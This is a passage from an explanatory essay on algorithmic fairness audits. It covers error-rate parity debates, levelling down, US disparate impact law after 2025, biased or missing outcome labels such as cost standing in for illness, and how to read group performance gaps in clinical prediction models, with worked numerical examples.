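| Papers that deserve an A | 20 | 10 |
| Papers that deserve a B | 10 | 20 |
| Papers that receive a B | 10 | 20 |
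| Papers that receive a B but deserve an A | 2 | 4 |
| False positive rate | 10% | 40% |

Filbert, a student in section 2, deserved an A but received a B. He complains that he was four times as likely to get the wrong grade as he would have been in section 1. Long answers that 20% of the teacher's Bs are wrong in both sections, so Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in section 1. Long argues that if the members of a group have no reason to prefer being in another group, they have no complaint about unfairness between the groups.

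The example is weaker than Long suggests. An A is correct for 18 of the 20 students who receive one in section 1, but for only 6 of 10 in section 2, so the grades are not fully calibrated. Even if both grades were right 80% of the time in both sections, the false positive rates would still differ, at about 7% in section 1 and 47% in section 2. But if the papers that deserved an A looked equally good in both sections, a teacher applying one standard would misgrade them equally often. Either the good papers in section 2 were harder to recognise or the teacher marked them differently, and Filbert can reasonably ask which.

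Long's second argument is stronger. Suppose a court used COMPAS to give money to defendants at high risk of rearrest. To equalise false positive rates, it would have to set a higher bar for Black defendants and refuse some of them money while paying white defendants who were equally at risk. Long would accept different thresholds if, for example, detention did more harm to Black defendants. The harm would then justify the difference, regardless of base rates. He also accepts that a high false positive rate can damage a community because many people are jailed unnecessarily.

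Hellman and Long therefore agree that unequal error rates can be a symptom of unfairness but do not prove it. Hellman thinks a gap is a moral reason to spend more on checking the data and to hesitate before using them. Long would instead reserve the word "bias" for miscalibration and badly chosen thresholds, because otherwise almost every predictive system would count as biased. He is right that calibration matters to action as well as belief, since a miscalibrated score changes who goes to jail. But Hellman gives an auditor better guidance on what to do after finding a gap.

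### Reaching parity by levelling down

A gap between groups can also shrink because a system gets worse. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this levelling down and illustrate it with a tool that predicts lung cancer. The numbers below are invented. Suppose 100 white and 100 Black patients will develop cancer, and the hospital can choose between four versions of the tool.

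| Version | White patients flagged | Black patients flagged | Gap | Cancers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80 | 60 | 20 | 60 |
| Flags more Black patients | 80 | 70 | 10 | 50 |
| Also flags fewer white patients | 70 | 70 | 0 | 60 |
| Less accurate for everyone | 55 | 55 | 0 | 90 |

The second version misses the fewest cancers and serves Black patients as well as any of the four. An auditor who looked only at the gap would choose the third or fourth instead. The third misses ten more cancers in white patients without helping any Black patient. The fourth achieves perfect equality of opportunity but serves both groups worse than the original did.

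Levelling down is a predictable result of how developers usually pursue parity. They look for the model that equalises a rate with the smallest loss of overall accuracy. Changing the least certain predictions reduces accuracy the least, and both groups have some of these. Raising them for one group and lowering them for the other closes the gap with little loss of accuracy.

Mittelstadt and colleagues ran introductory examples from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. In each example they report, the software raised the rate for the disadvantaged group and lowered it for the advantaged one. They also cite a study by Zietlow and colleagues, which found that most fairness methods in computer vision improved equality of opportunity by lowering the average true positive rate of every group.

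The objection applies only when one group's loss does not produce the other's gain. If a hospital had a fixed number of scans and gave some white patients' places to Black patients at higher risk, it would be redistributing care. Jobs and college places are often fixed in number too, so levelling down is a bigger concern in medical screening than in hiring. Mittelstadt and colleagues recommend setting a minimum rate for every group. With a minimum of 70%, the hospital could choose the second version. Audits usually report only the difference between groups, but readers need each group's rate before and after the change to spot levelling down.

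### Judging the institution as well as the model

Green thinks the whole debate is too narrow. He uses "formal fairness" to mean treating people with similar characteristics alike at the moment of decision. A college that admits on grades alone meets this standard. Substantive fairness also depends on the social hierarchy that produced the grades and what happens to the people the college rejects. Green recommends reducing both the inequalities that influence a decision and the harm that an unfavourable decision causes.

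He says this is a way around the impossibility theorems. The theorems still hold, but their consequences can become much less serious. In the COMPAS sentencing example, where a flag added 12 months, the average racial gap among people who did not reoffend was about two and a half months. If a flag added one month, the gap would be about six days, although every fairness metric would be unchanged. Better schools or fairer policing could narrow the base rates themselves, but not in time for a court that has to set bail tomorrow.

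Selbst and colleagues (2019) use "framing trap" for the mistake of analysing an algorithm apart from its social and organisational setting. Narayanan, who co-wrote *Fairness and Machine Learning*, applies the same idea to bail in Kentucky. Introducing risk assessment there benefited white defendants more than Black defendants. This happened because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail practices in response more than judges in racially mixed urban areas did, not because the tool was more biased than the judges. No one could have predicted this difference from an audit of the scores alone.

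Narayanan also argues that comparing groups can distract from whether a system should exist. Vendors of hiring software advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but he knows of none that has allowed an independent audit of whether its product predicts job performance. Journalists found that one video-interview tool gave the same candidate a much higher score when they digitally added a bookshelf to the background. In a large sample, a tool that picked applicants at random would have nearly the same selection rates and error rates across groups, so it would pass an audit of either even though its picks would not predict job performance.

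The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* calls complaints like these non-comparative, because they do not depend on how one group fares against another. Narayanan cites a study of pretrial detention by Stevenson and Mayson, who asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various periods in jail. The answers implied that even a short detention does so much harm that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify it. Stevenson and Mayson concluded that no existing tool can identify people who pose such a risk, an objection that would stand even if error rates were equal across groups.

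The metrics are still useful because they reveal differences in error rates that people rarely notice from individual cases, where each mistake looks isolated. Mittelstadt and colleagues value parity metrics as a warning that a system may be harming groups in different ways, though they oppose using them to choose a model. Narayanan also accepts them as diagnostics, and notes that public scrutiny of disparities has led to changes. Amazon scrapped a CV-screening tool that was biased by gender, and British police changed a risk tool over concerns that it disproportionately flagged people from poorer neighbourhoods. The Kentucky finding also came from comparing racial groups, but that comparison covered the judges' decisions as well as the scores.

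### What a disparate impact claim requires

A disparate impact claim has several stages, and Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, explain how much of it an impact ratio leaves out. In outline:

1. The claimant presents statistical evidence that a neutral practice disadvantages a protected group, and shows that the practice causes the disparity.
2. The defendant tries to justify the practice. An employer, for example, may show that a hiring requirement serves the needs of the job.
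3. The claimant can still win if a less discriminatory alternative would serve the same purpose.

A fairness metric helps mainly with the first stage, and even there the court must make choices that can't be reduced to a formula. If women allege that a fire department discriminates in hiring for Brooklyn, the court must decide whether to compare its firefighters with the population of Brooklyn or of New York City as a whole. Some claims have failed because the claimants chose too broad a population. Standard significance tests also occasionally give conflicting results, and the court must then decide which to trust on the facts of the case.

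Watkins and colleagues describe the four-fifths rule as a screen that regulators with limited resources use outside court, and only in employment. Judges give more weight to significance tests. *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* also says that the rule is not a legal test for discrimination, and that it often flags practices that need no further scrutiny and misses others that need it.

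Fairness software nevertheless treats the screen as a pass-fail test. Aequitas, one of the toolkits that Watkins and colleagues reviewed, applies a range of 0.8 to 1.25 to other metrics too, including false positive rates, and its guidance to users is that an audit within this range "will pass". A common definition in the research literature also compares each group with the majority instead of the group with the highest selection rate. Suppose an employer selects 40% of white, 60% of Asian and 34% of Black applicants. The ratio for Black applicants is 0.85 when compared with the white majority, which passes, but 0.57 when compared with Asian applicants, which fails.

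Equalising false positive rates usually means using a different threshold for each group. This can create a legal problem for an employer or court, since US law restricts treating people differently because of race. Hellman argues that the law permits more uses of race than many developers assume. She thinks a tool may be able to use race to decide which other facts are predictive for each group without clearly breaking the rule against unequal treatment. For instance, such a tool might count unstable housing for white defendants only.

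A fixed cut-off also fits poorly with European law. In an earlier article, *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2021), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell argue that EU courts judge a disparity in the context of each case. A company therefore has little assurance that a ratio accepted in one case will be accepted in the next.

### The federal retreat and the states' response

The US government has largely stopped enforcing disparate impact law. Executive Order 14281 of April 2025 made it national policy to eliminate disparate impact liability as far as possible, according to DCI Consulting's *More States Uphold Disparate Impact Theory Despite Federal Opposition*. The EEOC then announced that from September 30, 2025 it would no longer investigate cases based solely on disparate impact. Late that year, the Department of Justice also changed its rules to end disparate impact enforcement against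 organisations that receive federal money.

In June 2026 the department's Office of Legal Counsel issued an opinion that certain EEOC guidelines are unconstitutional because they rest on disparate impact alone, without enough regard to the employer's intent. National Law Review's *The Death of Disparate Impact?* (2026) stresses that this is only the office's opinion. The EEOC has also said it will not bring or continue lawsuits based on disparate impact. Lawyers' accounts of its existing cases differ. The law firm Epstein Becker Green reports that the agency dropped them a month after the executive order, while Mondaq's *Disparate Impact, Divergent Paths* calls their fate unclear.

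Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, as Congress amended it in 1991, still allows disparate impact claims in employment, and workers can bring them without the EEOC's support. The attorneys general of Massachusetts and 13 other states made this argument in their September 2026 *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*. They wrote that they would continue to enforce civil rights law, and that neither the president nor federal agencies can rewrite laws passed by Congress. Their guidance also requires the harm to be unjustified, so an unequal selection rate alone does not establish liability.

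Some states have also strengthened their own laws. New Jersey and New York adopted disparate impact protections in late 2025, and Illinois followed on July 31, 2026 with a law that takes effect in January 2027 (Barnes & Thornburg, *The State of Employment Law*). Under New Jersey's rules, which cover automated hiring tools, a practice with a legitimate purpose may still be unlawful if a less discriminatory alternative would serve that purpose (JD Supra, *New Jersey AG Announces Comprehensive Disparate Impact Rules*). In housing, 15 states and the District of Columbia sued the federal housing department in March 2026. They allege that the department is unlawfully using funding conditions to limit state and local enforcement (National Law Review, *State AGs Sue HUD Over Guidance Narrowing Fair Housing Enforcement*, 2026).

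Texas has taken the opposite approach. Its AI law prohibits systems built or used with the intent to discriminate, and states that a disparate impact alone is not enough to show that intent, according to National Law Review. If an employer used one hiring tool in both states, the same audit result could help a claimant under New Jersey law but not be enough to prove a violation of the Texas statute. An applicant in Texas could still sue under Title VII.

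## When the recorded outcome is the wrong standard of truth

Ethical and legal arguments about a disparity assume that the auditor measured it correctly. Most fairness metrics compare decisions with recorded outcomes, such as missed payments, hospital bills or new arrests, on the assumption that the records are correct. If the records are wrong more often for one group than for another, the metric will be wrong too, and the auditor won't be able to tell from the calculation.

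More data will not necessarily correct errors in the recorded outcome. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) gives the example of height on dating websites. Men and women both exaggerate their height, but men do so more often and by larger amounts. A researcher who averaged a million profiles would still overestimate the height difference between men and women.

A record can also be an accurate measurement of the wrong thing. Jacobs and Wallach distinguish a construct, which nobody can observe directly, from the measurement that stands in for it. Need for medical care is a construct, and the cost of a patient's care is one possible measurement of it. Construct validity is the extent to which a measurement captures what it is meant to capture. Jacobs and Wallach treat it as a matter of degree and divide it into seven aspects, four of which are especially useful for checking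 a recorded outcome:

- Content validity asks whether the measurement covers the whole construct and nothing else. The cost of care reflects access to doctors as well as illness.
- Convergent validity asks whether it agrees with established measurements of the same construct. One US teacher received a low score from a model based on pupils' test results, although her principal, her colleagues and her pupils' parents all praised her.
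- Discriminant validity asks whether it has picked up something else by accident, such as race.
- Predictive validity asks whether it predicts related facts that played no part in building it. A good measure of medical need should predict blood test results.

Agreement between measurements can be falsely reassuring if they share a flaw. Jacobs and Wallach expect COMPAS scores to correlate with scores from other tools that also use arrests as a proxy for crime, but that correlation would not show how well arrests represent crime.

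### An algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness

The best-known case of a misleading outcome comes from *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), which studied commercial software that US health systems used to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional primary care appointments. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers applied tools of this kind to about 200 million people a year. Outside researchers can rarely see how such products work, but this team had the software's inputs and scores, the outcome it predicted, and the patients' medical records.

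The data came from primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The main sample had 6,079 insured patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white and no other race, also all insured. The software used the previous year's insurance claims but not race. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

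The programme was meant for patients with the greatest health needs, but the developer had trained the software to predict total medical spending. The researchers therefore tested calibration against both spending and health.

| At the same risk score | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Annual cost, median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Annual cost, top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
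| Active chronic conditions, 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

An auditor who used cost as the outcome would have passed the software, because Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. But at the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than white patients. At the same score, they also had worse results for blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function, cholesterol and anaemia.

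The two results are consistent because the hospital's Black patients generated lower costs than equally sick white patients. The gap was $1,801 a year between patients with the same number of chronic conditions and $1,144 between patients with the same specific conditions. The software learned this pattern correctly, so it gave a Black patient a lower score than an equally sick white patient. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several causes for the lower costs, including trouble getting to appointments, mistrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors.

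To estimate how many places were at stake, the researchers simulated replacing white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it until the Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally healthy. The Black share of automatically selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

People often misread this result. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, attribute the increase to replacing cost with a closer measure of need. Obermeyer and colleagues tested that change in a separate experiment and found a smaller effect. They trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the outcome each model predicted, and compared the patients in the top 3% of each model's scores.

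| Outcome the model predicted | Black share of top 3% | Share of all costs in top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

A developer could defend any of these outcomes as a sign of who would benefit from the programme, yet the choice almost doubled the Black share. The count of chronic conditions is also imperfect, because it includes only conditions a doctor has diagnosed. If Black patients saw doctors less often and so had more undiagnosed illness, the true gap in health was larger than the study found.

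Doctors did little to correct the scores. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. If the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3%, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level would have raised the figure to 26.9%.

### What changed after the study

These figures describe one hospital's patients and the software it used a decade ago. The developer, Optum, repeated the analysis on its own national data for 3,695,943 insured patients and confirmed the problem. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Optum and the researchers then replaced cost with an index that combined predicted cost and predicted health, without changing the rest of the model. Obermeyer and colleagues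 report that the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. At the time of publication, they hoped to include the improvements in a later version of the product.

Optum still called the researchers' conclusion "misleading", according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. The company said the cost model was only one of many inputs used to choose patients, and that the most important was the doctor's expertise. The hospital's enrolment figures give that defence little support.

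In October 2019, two New York State regulators told Optum's parent company, UnitedHealth Group, to show that the product was not discriminatory or stop using it, as Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* reported. Another developer, the consulting firm Milliman (2020), applied the study's definition of bias to two of its own models for Medicare patients and reported no sign of racial bias. Milliman was testing its own product, but it did compare scores with sickness.

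Some members of the original team later turned the lesson into a procedure in *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021), which draws on work with dozens of healthcare providers, insurers, technology companies and regulators. It tells organisations to list their algorithms and then, according to TechTarget, to record each one's ideal and actual targets in a table. For the hospital software, the entries would have been "need for care" and "cost of care", so a reader could have spotted the mismatch before anyone computed a metric.

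Researchers disagree about whether standard validity checks would have caught the flaw in using cost as a proxy for illness. *AI and the Reproduction of Health Inequity* (2026) proposes auditing the proxy before deployment, and argues that testing calibration by group on linked insurance and clinical data would have exposed the problem. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that a conventional check would have cleared cost as a reliable measure of how much care people use. Both claims are plausible. Cost measures use well, and sicker patients cost more on average. The flaw appears only when someone compares cost with illness separately for each race, and Jacobs and Wallach's version of construct validity includes that comparison.

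### Arrests as a record of crime

The evidence on COMPAS and PATTERN, the federal prison tool, comes largely from data on new arrests. Jacobs and Wallach point out that arrest data include false arrests and omit crimes that lead to no arrest. These errors may also differ by race. Obermeyer and colleagues, citing work by Lum and Isaac, note that measured crime partly reflects closer scrutiny of some groups.

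An invented example shows how this affects an audit. Suppose two groups, each with 1,000 people, behave identically. In each group, 300 commit a crime, and a tool flags 240 of them and 160 of the other 700. Police arrest half of the offenders in group A, which they watch closely, and 30% of those in group B. They arrest no innocent people, and the flag does not affect whom they arrest.

| | Group A | Group B |
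|---|---|---|
| Flagged people who commit a crime | 240 of 400 (60%) | 240 of 400 (60%) |
| Flagged people who are arrested | 120 of 400 (30%) | 72 of 400 (18%) |
| False positive rate, measured by crime | 160/700 = 23% | 160/700 = 23% |
| False positive rate, measured by arrest | 280/850 = 33% | 328/910 = 36% |
| True positive rate, measured by crime | 240/300 = 80% | 240/300 = 80% |
| True positive rate, measured by arrest | 120/150 = 80% | 72/90 = 80% |

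The tool treats the groups identically, but an auditor with arrest records would conclude it is biased against group B, because flagged members of group B are arrested much less often. If the developer responded by flagging fewer people in group B or more in group A, group A, which is closely policed, would end up worse off. The true positive rate is still accurate only because the arrested offenders in this example are a representative sample of all offenders.

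The same reasoning applies to PATTERN's results. Black men were rearrested 6.6 points less often than white men with the same score. If police are more likely to arrest Black men for the same conduct, the gap in actual offending is wider, and PATTERN overstates Black men's risk by more than the official review found. If police are less likely to arrest them for some crimes, the effect is the opposite. Finding out which is true requires a measure of offending other than rearrest, such as surveys of victims or of people's own behaviour. Those surveys have errors too.

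The Bureau of Prisons' plan to use reconvictions would exclude arrests that did not lead to a conviction. It would still miss crimes that police never detected, and factors other than policing also affect convictions. Kusner and Loftus (2020) warn in *The long road to fairer algorithms* that a record of previous offences can reflect bias in plea bargaining as well as in policing.

### Outcomes that nobody gets to see

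Some people have no recorded outcome. A lender learns whether someone repays only if it makes the loan, and a court learns whether a defendant is rearrested only if a judge releases them. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because an earlier decision determines whose outcomes are recorded.

Suppose two groups, A and B, each contain 100 defendants who would not be rearrested if released. A tool wrongly flags 40 of them in each group. Judges release everyone without a flag but detain more of the flagged defendants in group B than in group A.

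| Defendants who would not be rearrested | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged and detained | 10 | 30 |
| Flagged and released | 30 | 10 |
| Not flagged, released | 60 | 60 |
| Actual false positive rate | 40/100 = 40% | 40/100 = 40% |
| False positive rate among those released | 30/90 = 33% | 10/70 = 14% |

The tool's false positive rate in group B is actually 40%, but only 14% in the recorded data, so the tool appears to flag harmless defendants much less often there than in group A. Yet judges jailed three times as many harmless people in group B as in group A, and each of those detentions removed one of the tool's false positives from the data.

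Selective labels can also hide a real gap. Suppose a lender has approved only people with long credit histories and now wants to audit a new model on its past loans. In each group, 100 applicants would repay.

| Applicants who would repay | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Long history | 80, of whom the model approves 72 | 50, of whom the model approves 45 |
| Short history | 20, of whom the model approves 8 | 50, of whom the model approves 20 |
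| True positive rate in the lender's records | 72/80 = 90% | 45/50 = 90% |
| Actual true positive rate | 80/100 = 80% | 65/100 = 65% |

The lender would report perfect equality of opportunity, even though the model rejects 35% of good borrowers in group B and 20% in group A.

An auditor can estimate the missing outcomes from similar people whose outcomes are known. This works only if the file contains all the relevant information that the earlier decision-makers had. A judge, for example, may have seen how a defendant behaved in court, which the file doesn't record. The method also requires known outcomes for similar people, and this lender has none for applicants with a short credit history because it has never approved one. It could lend to a random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse and see who repays, but it would have to accept the losses. Few courts would release defendants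 at random to collect the same kind of data.

A more cautious method is to calculate the best and worst cases. Suppose that judges in the bail example detained 20 flagged defendants in group A and 50 in group B, including the 10 and 30 harmless ones in the table. If every detainee would have been rearrested, the false positive rates are the recorded 33% in group A and 14% in group B. If none would have been, the rates are 45% (50/110) and 50% (60/120). The auditor can say only that the rate is between 33% and 45% in group A and between 14% and 50% in group B, so the auditor can't tell which group has the higher rate.

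The 2024 review of PATTERN is less exposed to this problem, because the scores had no influence on who was released.

### A fair result that depended on biased labels

In hiring, the recorded outcome is often an earlier human decision. *The Illusion of Fairness* (Sariola, Button and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when those decisions were discriminatory. It uses an experiment in which Neumark, Burn and Button sent more than 40,000 fictitious CVs to 13,371 job openings in 11 US cities. The CVs for each job showed comparable skills and experience but different ages, so the researchers could attribute the difference in callbacks to age. Employers called back 19% of the applicants aged about 30 and 14% of those aged about 50 or 65.

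Sariola and colleagues applied a common fairness fix before training models to imitate the employers. They randomly deleted rejected older applicants from the training data until both age groups had the same callback rate. Each model then selected the top 16% of applicants in a separate test set. A false positive was a selected applicant labeled "no callback".

The researchers first tested a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, against the employers' real decisions. The false positive rate was about 3 points higher for older applicants, so the fix seemed to have slightly overcorrected. They then changed some younger applicants' callbacks to rejections, and some older applicants' rejections to callbacks, until the two groups' callback rates matched. Measured against these altered labels, the false positive rate was 4 points higher for younger applicants. For a neural network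 treated the same way, the gap was 9.5 points, the source of the paper's headline figure of about 10%.

A false positive here benefits the applicant, so a higher false positive rate for younger people means that the model errs in their favour more often. The paper gives an example with round numbers in which the classifier's decisions never change.

| | Applicants labelled "no callback" | Of these, selected by the classifier | False positive rate |
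|---|---|---|---|
| Younger, original labels | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| Older, original labels | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Younger, corrected labels | 120 | 45 | 37.5% |
| Older, corrected labels | 80 | 5 | 6.3% |

The correction relabels 20 people in each group. The classifier had selected 15 of the 20 in each group. Those 15 become false positives in the younger group and stop being false positives in the older group. The gap grows from 10 points to 31.

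When the researchers corrected the training labels as well, the random forest's gap fell from 4.2 points to 1.7, and it ranked applicants slightly less well. They also resampled the data so that 90% of younger and 10% of older applicants spoke Spanish, a skill employers favoured. The neural network then appeared to disadvantage younger applicants by 11 points under the original labels, but older applicants by 27 points under the corrected ones.

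The result is a strong warning about biased test labels, but the size of the gap depends on how the labels are corrected. Equal callback rates are a reasonable target for CVs that researchers have matched, but may be the wrong one for a real applicant pool, where qualifications can differ between groups. To choose whose labels to change, the researchers used a model to estimate how much being younger would raise each applicant's chance of a callback, and said they would change the labels of people for whom age was decisive. The published algorithm does this for younger applicants, but among rejected older applicants it picks those with the *smallest* estimated effect. This may be a misprint; if not, the algorithm relabels the people whom age discrimination probably harmed least. The researchers acknowledge that they do not know any applicant's true quality, and they tested only one dataset.

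### Checking labels without a controlled experiment

Most auditors have no matched CVs, so they must make stronger assumptions. *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (2019) assumes that each person has an unbiased label that was altered by a possibly biased but otherwise accurate decision-maker. The method reweights the training examples to undo the alteration. Sariola and colleagues note that it mainly suits metrics that don't need unbiased labels, such as equal selection rates. Using it for error rates requires further assumptions.

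Other methods use software to find and correct suspicious labels. *Systematic analysis of the impact of label noise correction on ML Fairness* (2023) shows why they are hard to evaluate. The researchers had no clean labels to test against, so they ran a correction method on the test data too. If the method systematically misjudges one group, the test can contain the same error.

A safer approach is to add known biases to data deliberately. *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms* (2022) does this, then checks whether a fairness fix can recover the best possible model for the unbiased data. In theory, imposing equalized odds can recover that model when base rates are equal across groups. In the simulations, it generally failed when base rates differed, and larger differences made the results less stable. An auditor who assumes that passing equalized odds has cancelled out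 biased labels is therefore also assuming something about base rates that nobody can check from those labels.

When several outcomes are available, an auditor can compare them. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) describes a method called AEquity and tests it on the total cost, avoidable cost and chronic condition labels from the Obermeyer case. The paper reports that a racially balanced sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of the data, was enough to identify the least biased of the three. However, a method like this can only choose among the labels that were recorded, even if a different one would be better.

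Sensitivity analysis estimates how wrong the labels would have to be to change an audit's conclusion. *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics* (2023) flipped labels in test data and found that disparity metrics shifted, which is a particular concern for small groups. If a hospital's alert catches 8 of the 10 patients recorded as sick in a small group, its true positive rate is 80%. If one of the two patients it missed was not actually sick, the rate is 8 out of 9, or 89%.

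Flipping recorded outcomes at random is not enough if the errors favour one group. Kusner and Loftus recommend stating what might be distorting the data and testing how much the conclusion depends on it. In the arrest example, an auditor who suspected uneven policing could take the percentage of flagged people who were arrested in each group and divide it by the percentage of offenders assumed to be arrested in that group. If the assumed rates are 50% and 30%, the result is 60% for both groups and the apparent bias disappears, but if the assumed rates are equal, the bias remains. The auditor should publish both results, along with the evidence for each assumption.

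## Reading group differences in clinical models

Even if every recorded outcome is correct, error rates can differ between groups either because the model works less well for one group or because the groups contain different kinds of patients. A hospital's case mix is the range of patients it sees, including how sick they are, how old they are and how they reached the hospital. Many committees have to tell these causes apart, because 65% of US hospitals were using prediction tools in 2023, according to *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026).

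### One alert, two groups of patients

Suppose a hospital's model gives each patient a sepsis risk of 5%, 20% or 60%, and these figures are exactly right in both groups an auditor compares. Staff receive an alert for any risk of 15% or more. Each group has 1,000 patients, but more of group A arrive by ambulance, already very ill.

| Risk | Group A patients | Develop sepsis | Group B patients | Develop sepsis |
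|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (no alert) | 500 | 25 | 800 | 40 |
| 20% (alert) | 250 | 50 | 100 | 20 |
| 60% (alert) | 250 | 150 | 100 | 60 |
| Total | 1,000 | 225 | 1,000 | 120 |

The alert flags 89% of sepsis cases in group A and 67% in group B. It also gives false alarms for 39% of group A's patients without sepsis and 14% of group B's. The model therefore fails equalized odds badly, although it treats any two patients with the same risk alike. Its true positive rate is lower in group B because a third of that group's cases are in patients who looked low-risk.

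Now suppose some of group A's laboratory results stop reaching the model, so it can no longer tell the group's patients at 5% risk from those at 20%. It gives all 750 the average risk, 10%, and none of them triggers an alert.

| | Group A, full data | Group A, missing data | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 200/225 = 89% | 150/225 = 67% | 80/120 = 67% |
| False positive rate | 300/775 = 39% | 100/775 = 13% | 120/880 = 14% |
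| Positive predictive value | 200/500 = 40% | 150/250 = 60% | 80/200 = 40% |
| Sepsis cases missed | 25 | 75 | 40 |

The model now misses three times as many cases in group A, but its error rates for the two groups are within a percentage point of each other. Group A's scores are also still calibrated, since 75 of the 750 patients with a score of 10% develop sepsis. The positive predictive value for group A rises, which makes the model look better for that group.

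### Infra-marginality

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) explains the first half of this example through infra-marginality. Common legal and economic ideas of fairness concern the margin, meaning the borderline cases, and whether everyone faces the same threshold. Error rates also average over people far from the threshold, so they depend on the whole distribution of risk in a group. Groups with different base rates must have different risk distributions, whatever information the model uses, and groups with equal base rates can differ too, as in Hedden's coin example.

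A group's false positive rate can therefore change even when no one is treated differently. If the hospital admitted another 500 patients from group A, each with a 5% risk of sepsis, 475 of them would not develop it and would trigger no alert. Group A's false positive rate would fall from 39% to 24%. Corbett-Davies and Goel give an example in which prosecutors start charging more Black people with minor drug offences. Courts release these low-risk defendants before trial, so the false positive rate for Black defendants falls, even though the policy arguably harms Black people.

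They also showed how equal rates can hide a worse model, using the Broward County data from the COMPAS dispute. They predicted rearrest for violent offences and used AUC to measure how well the scores ranked people. AUC is how often someone who is rearrested scores higher than someone who is not. It was 0.76 for Black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants, but at a threshold of 25% the false positive rate was much higher for Black defendants. They then deliberately made the Black defendants' scores less informative by grouping low-risk and high-risk people together and giving everyone in the group the average score. By the time the false positive rates matched, the AUC for Black defendants had fallen to 0.57, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

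Corbett-Davies and Goel would rather estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and apply one threshold to everyone. *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) supports this with a proof that, within a margin, more accurate classifiers come closer to this ideal. The approach assumes that a mistake does about the same harm whoever suffers it, which Corbett-Davies and Goel accept is not always true. In the sepsis example we know every patient's true risk, but a hospital has only its model's estimates, so it can't attribute a gap to case mix without further evidence.

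### Using causal diagrams to investigate a gap

*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to test that explanation. A disaggregated evaluation reports results separately for each group. The paper uses diagrams with arrows between patients' characteristics and the outcome. In some diagrams the characteristics lead to the outcome, as when smoking causes lung disease. In others the outcome produces the characteristics, as when an infection causes a fever. In both kinds, groups can differ at either end of the arrow, which gives four basic patterns. The last column of the table below applies to models that do not use group membership.

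| Pattern | What differs between groups | What stays the same | What accounts for a performance gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Characteristics, such as age | Risk for people with the same characteristics | The characteristics |
| Outcome shift | Risk for people with the same characteristics | Characteristics | Neither characteristics nor outcome alone |
| Label shift | How common the disease is | How the disease presents | The outcome |
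| Presentation shift | How the disease presents | How common the disease is | Neither characteristics nor outcome alone |

The sepsis example with full data is a covariate shift. None of the four patterns guarantees equal performance across groups, even for the best possible model. In all of them except covariate shift, the best model needs the patient's group as an input, because the same characteristics imply different risks in different groups.

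An auditor can test whether characteristics account for a gap by reweighting the whole population to match one group's characteristics, recalculating the metric and comparing it with that group's actual result. In the sepsis example, reweighting all 2,000 patients to match group A's mix of true risks gives a true positive rate of 89%, the same as group A's actual rate, so case mix accounts for the whole gap. With the missing data, group A's actual rate is 67%, six points below the reweighted rate of 73%. This shortfall doesn't show in the raw rates because they are equal.

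Pfohl and colleagues checked their theory on simulated data, with 70,000 records for each pattern, and the results generally agreed with it. They then used California census records from 2013 to 2018 for two prediction tasks. When they predicted who earned more than $50,000, race and ethnicity added little, and other characteristics accounted for more of the gaps. When they predicted which people on low incomes had public health insurance, adding race and ethnicity improved the predictions for nearly every group, and the other characteristics generally did not account for the gaps.

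They advise auditors to report adjusted comparisons alongside ordinary group results, and to choose the adjustments based on how the data arose. Adjustment may not help if whether people are missing from the data depends on both their group and their outcome. For example, if doctors are less likely to send septic patients from one group to hospital, the hospital's records understate that group's risk. A model can then look well calibrated on those records but be wrong for the wider population, and the auditor can't detect this without an assumption about who is missing.

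### Missed cases, false alarms and limited places

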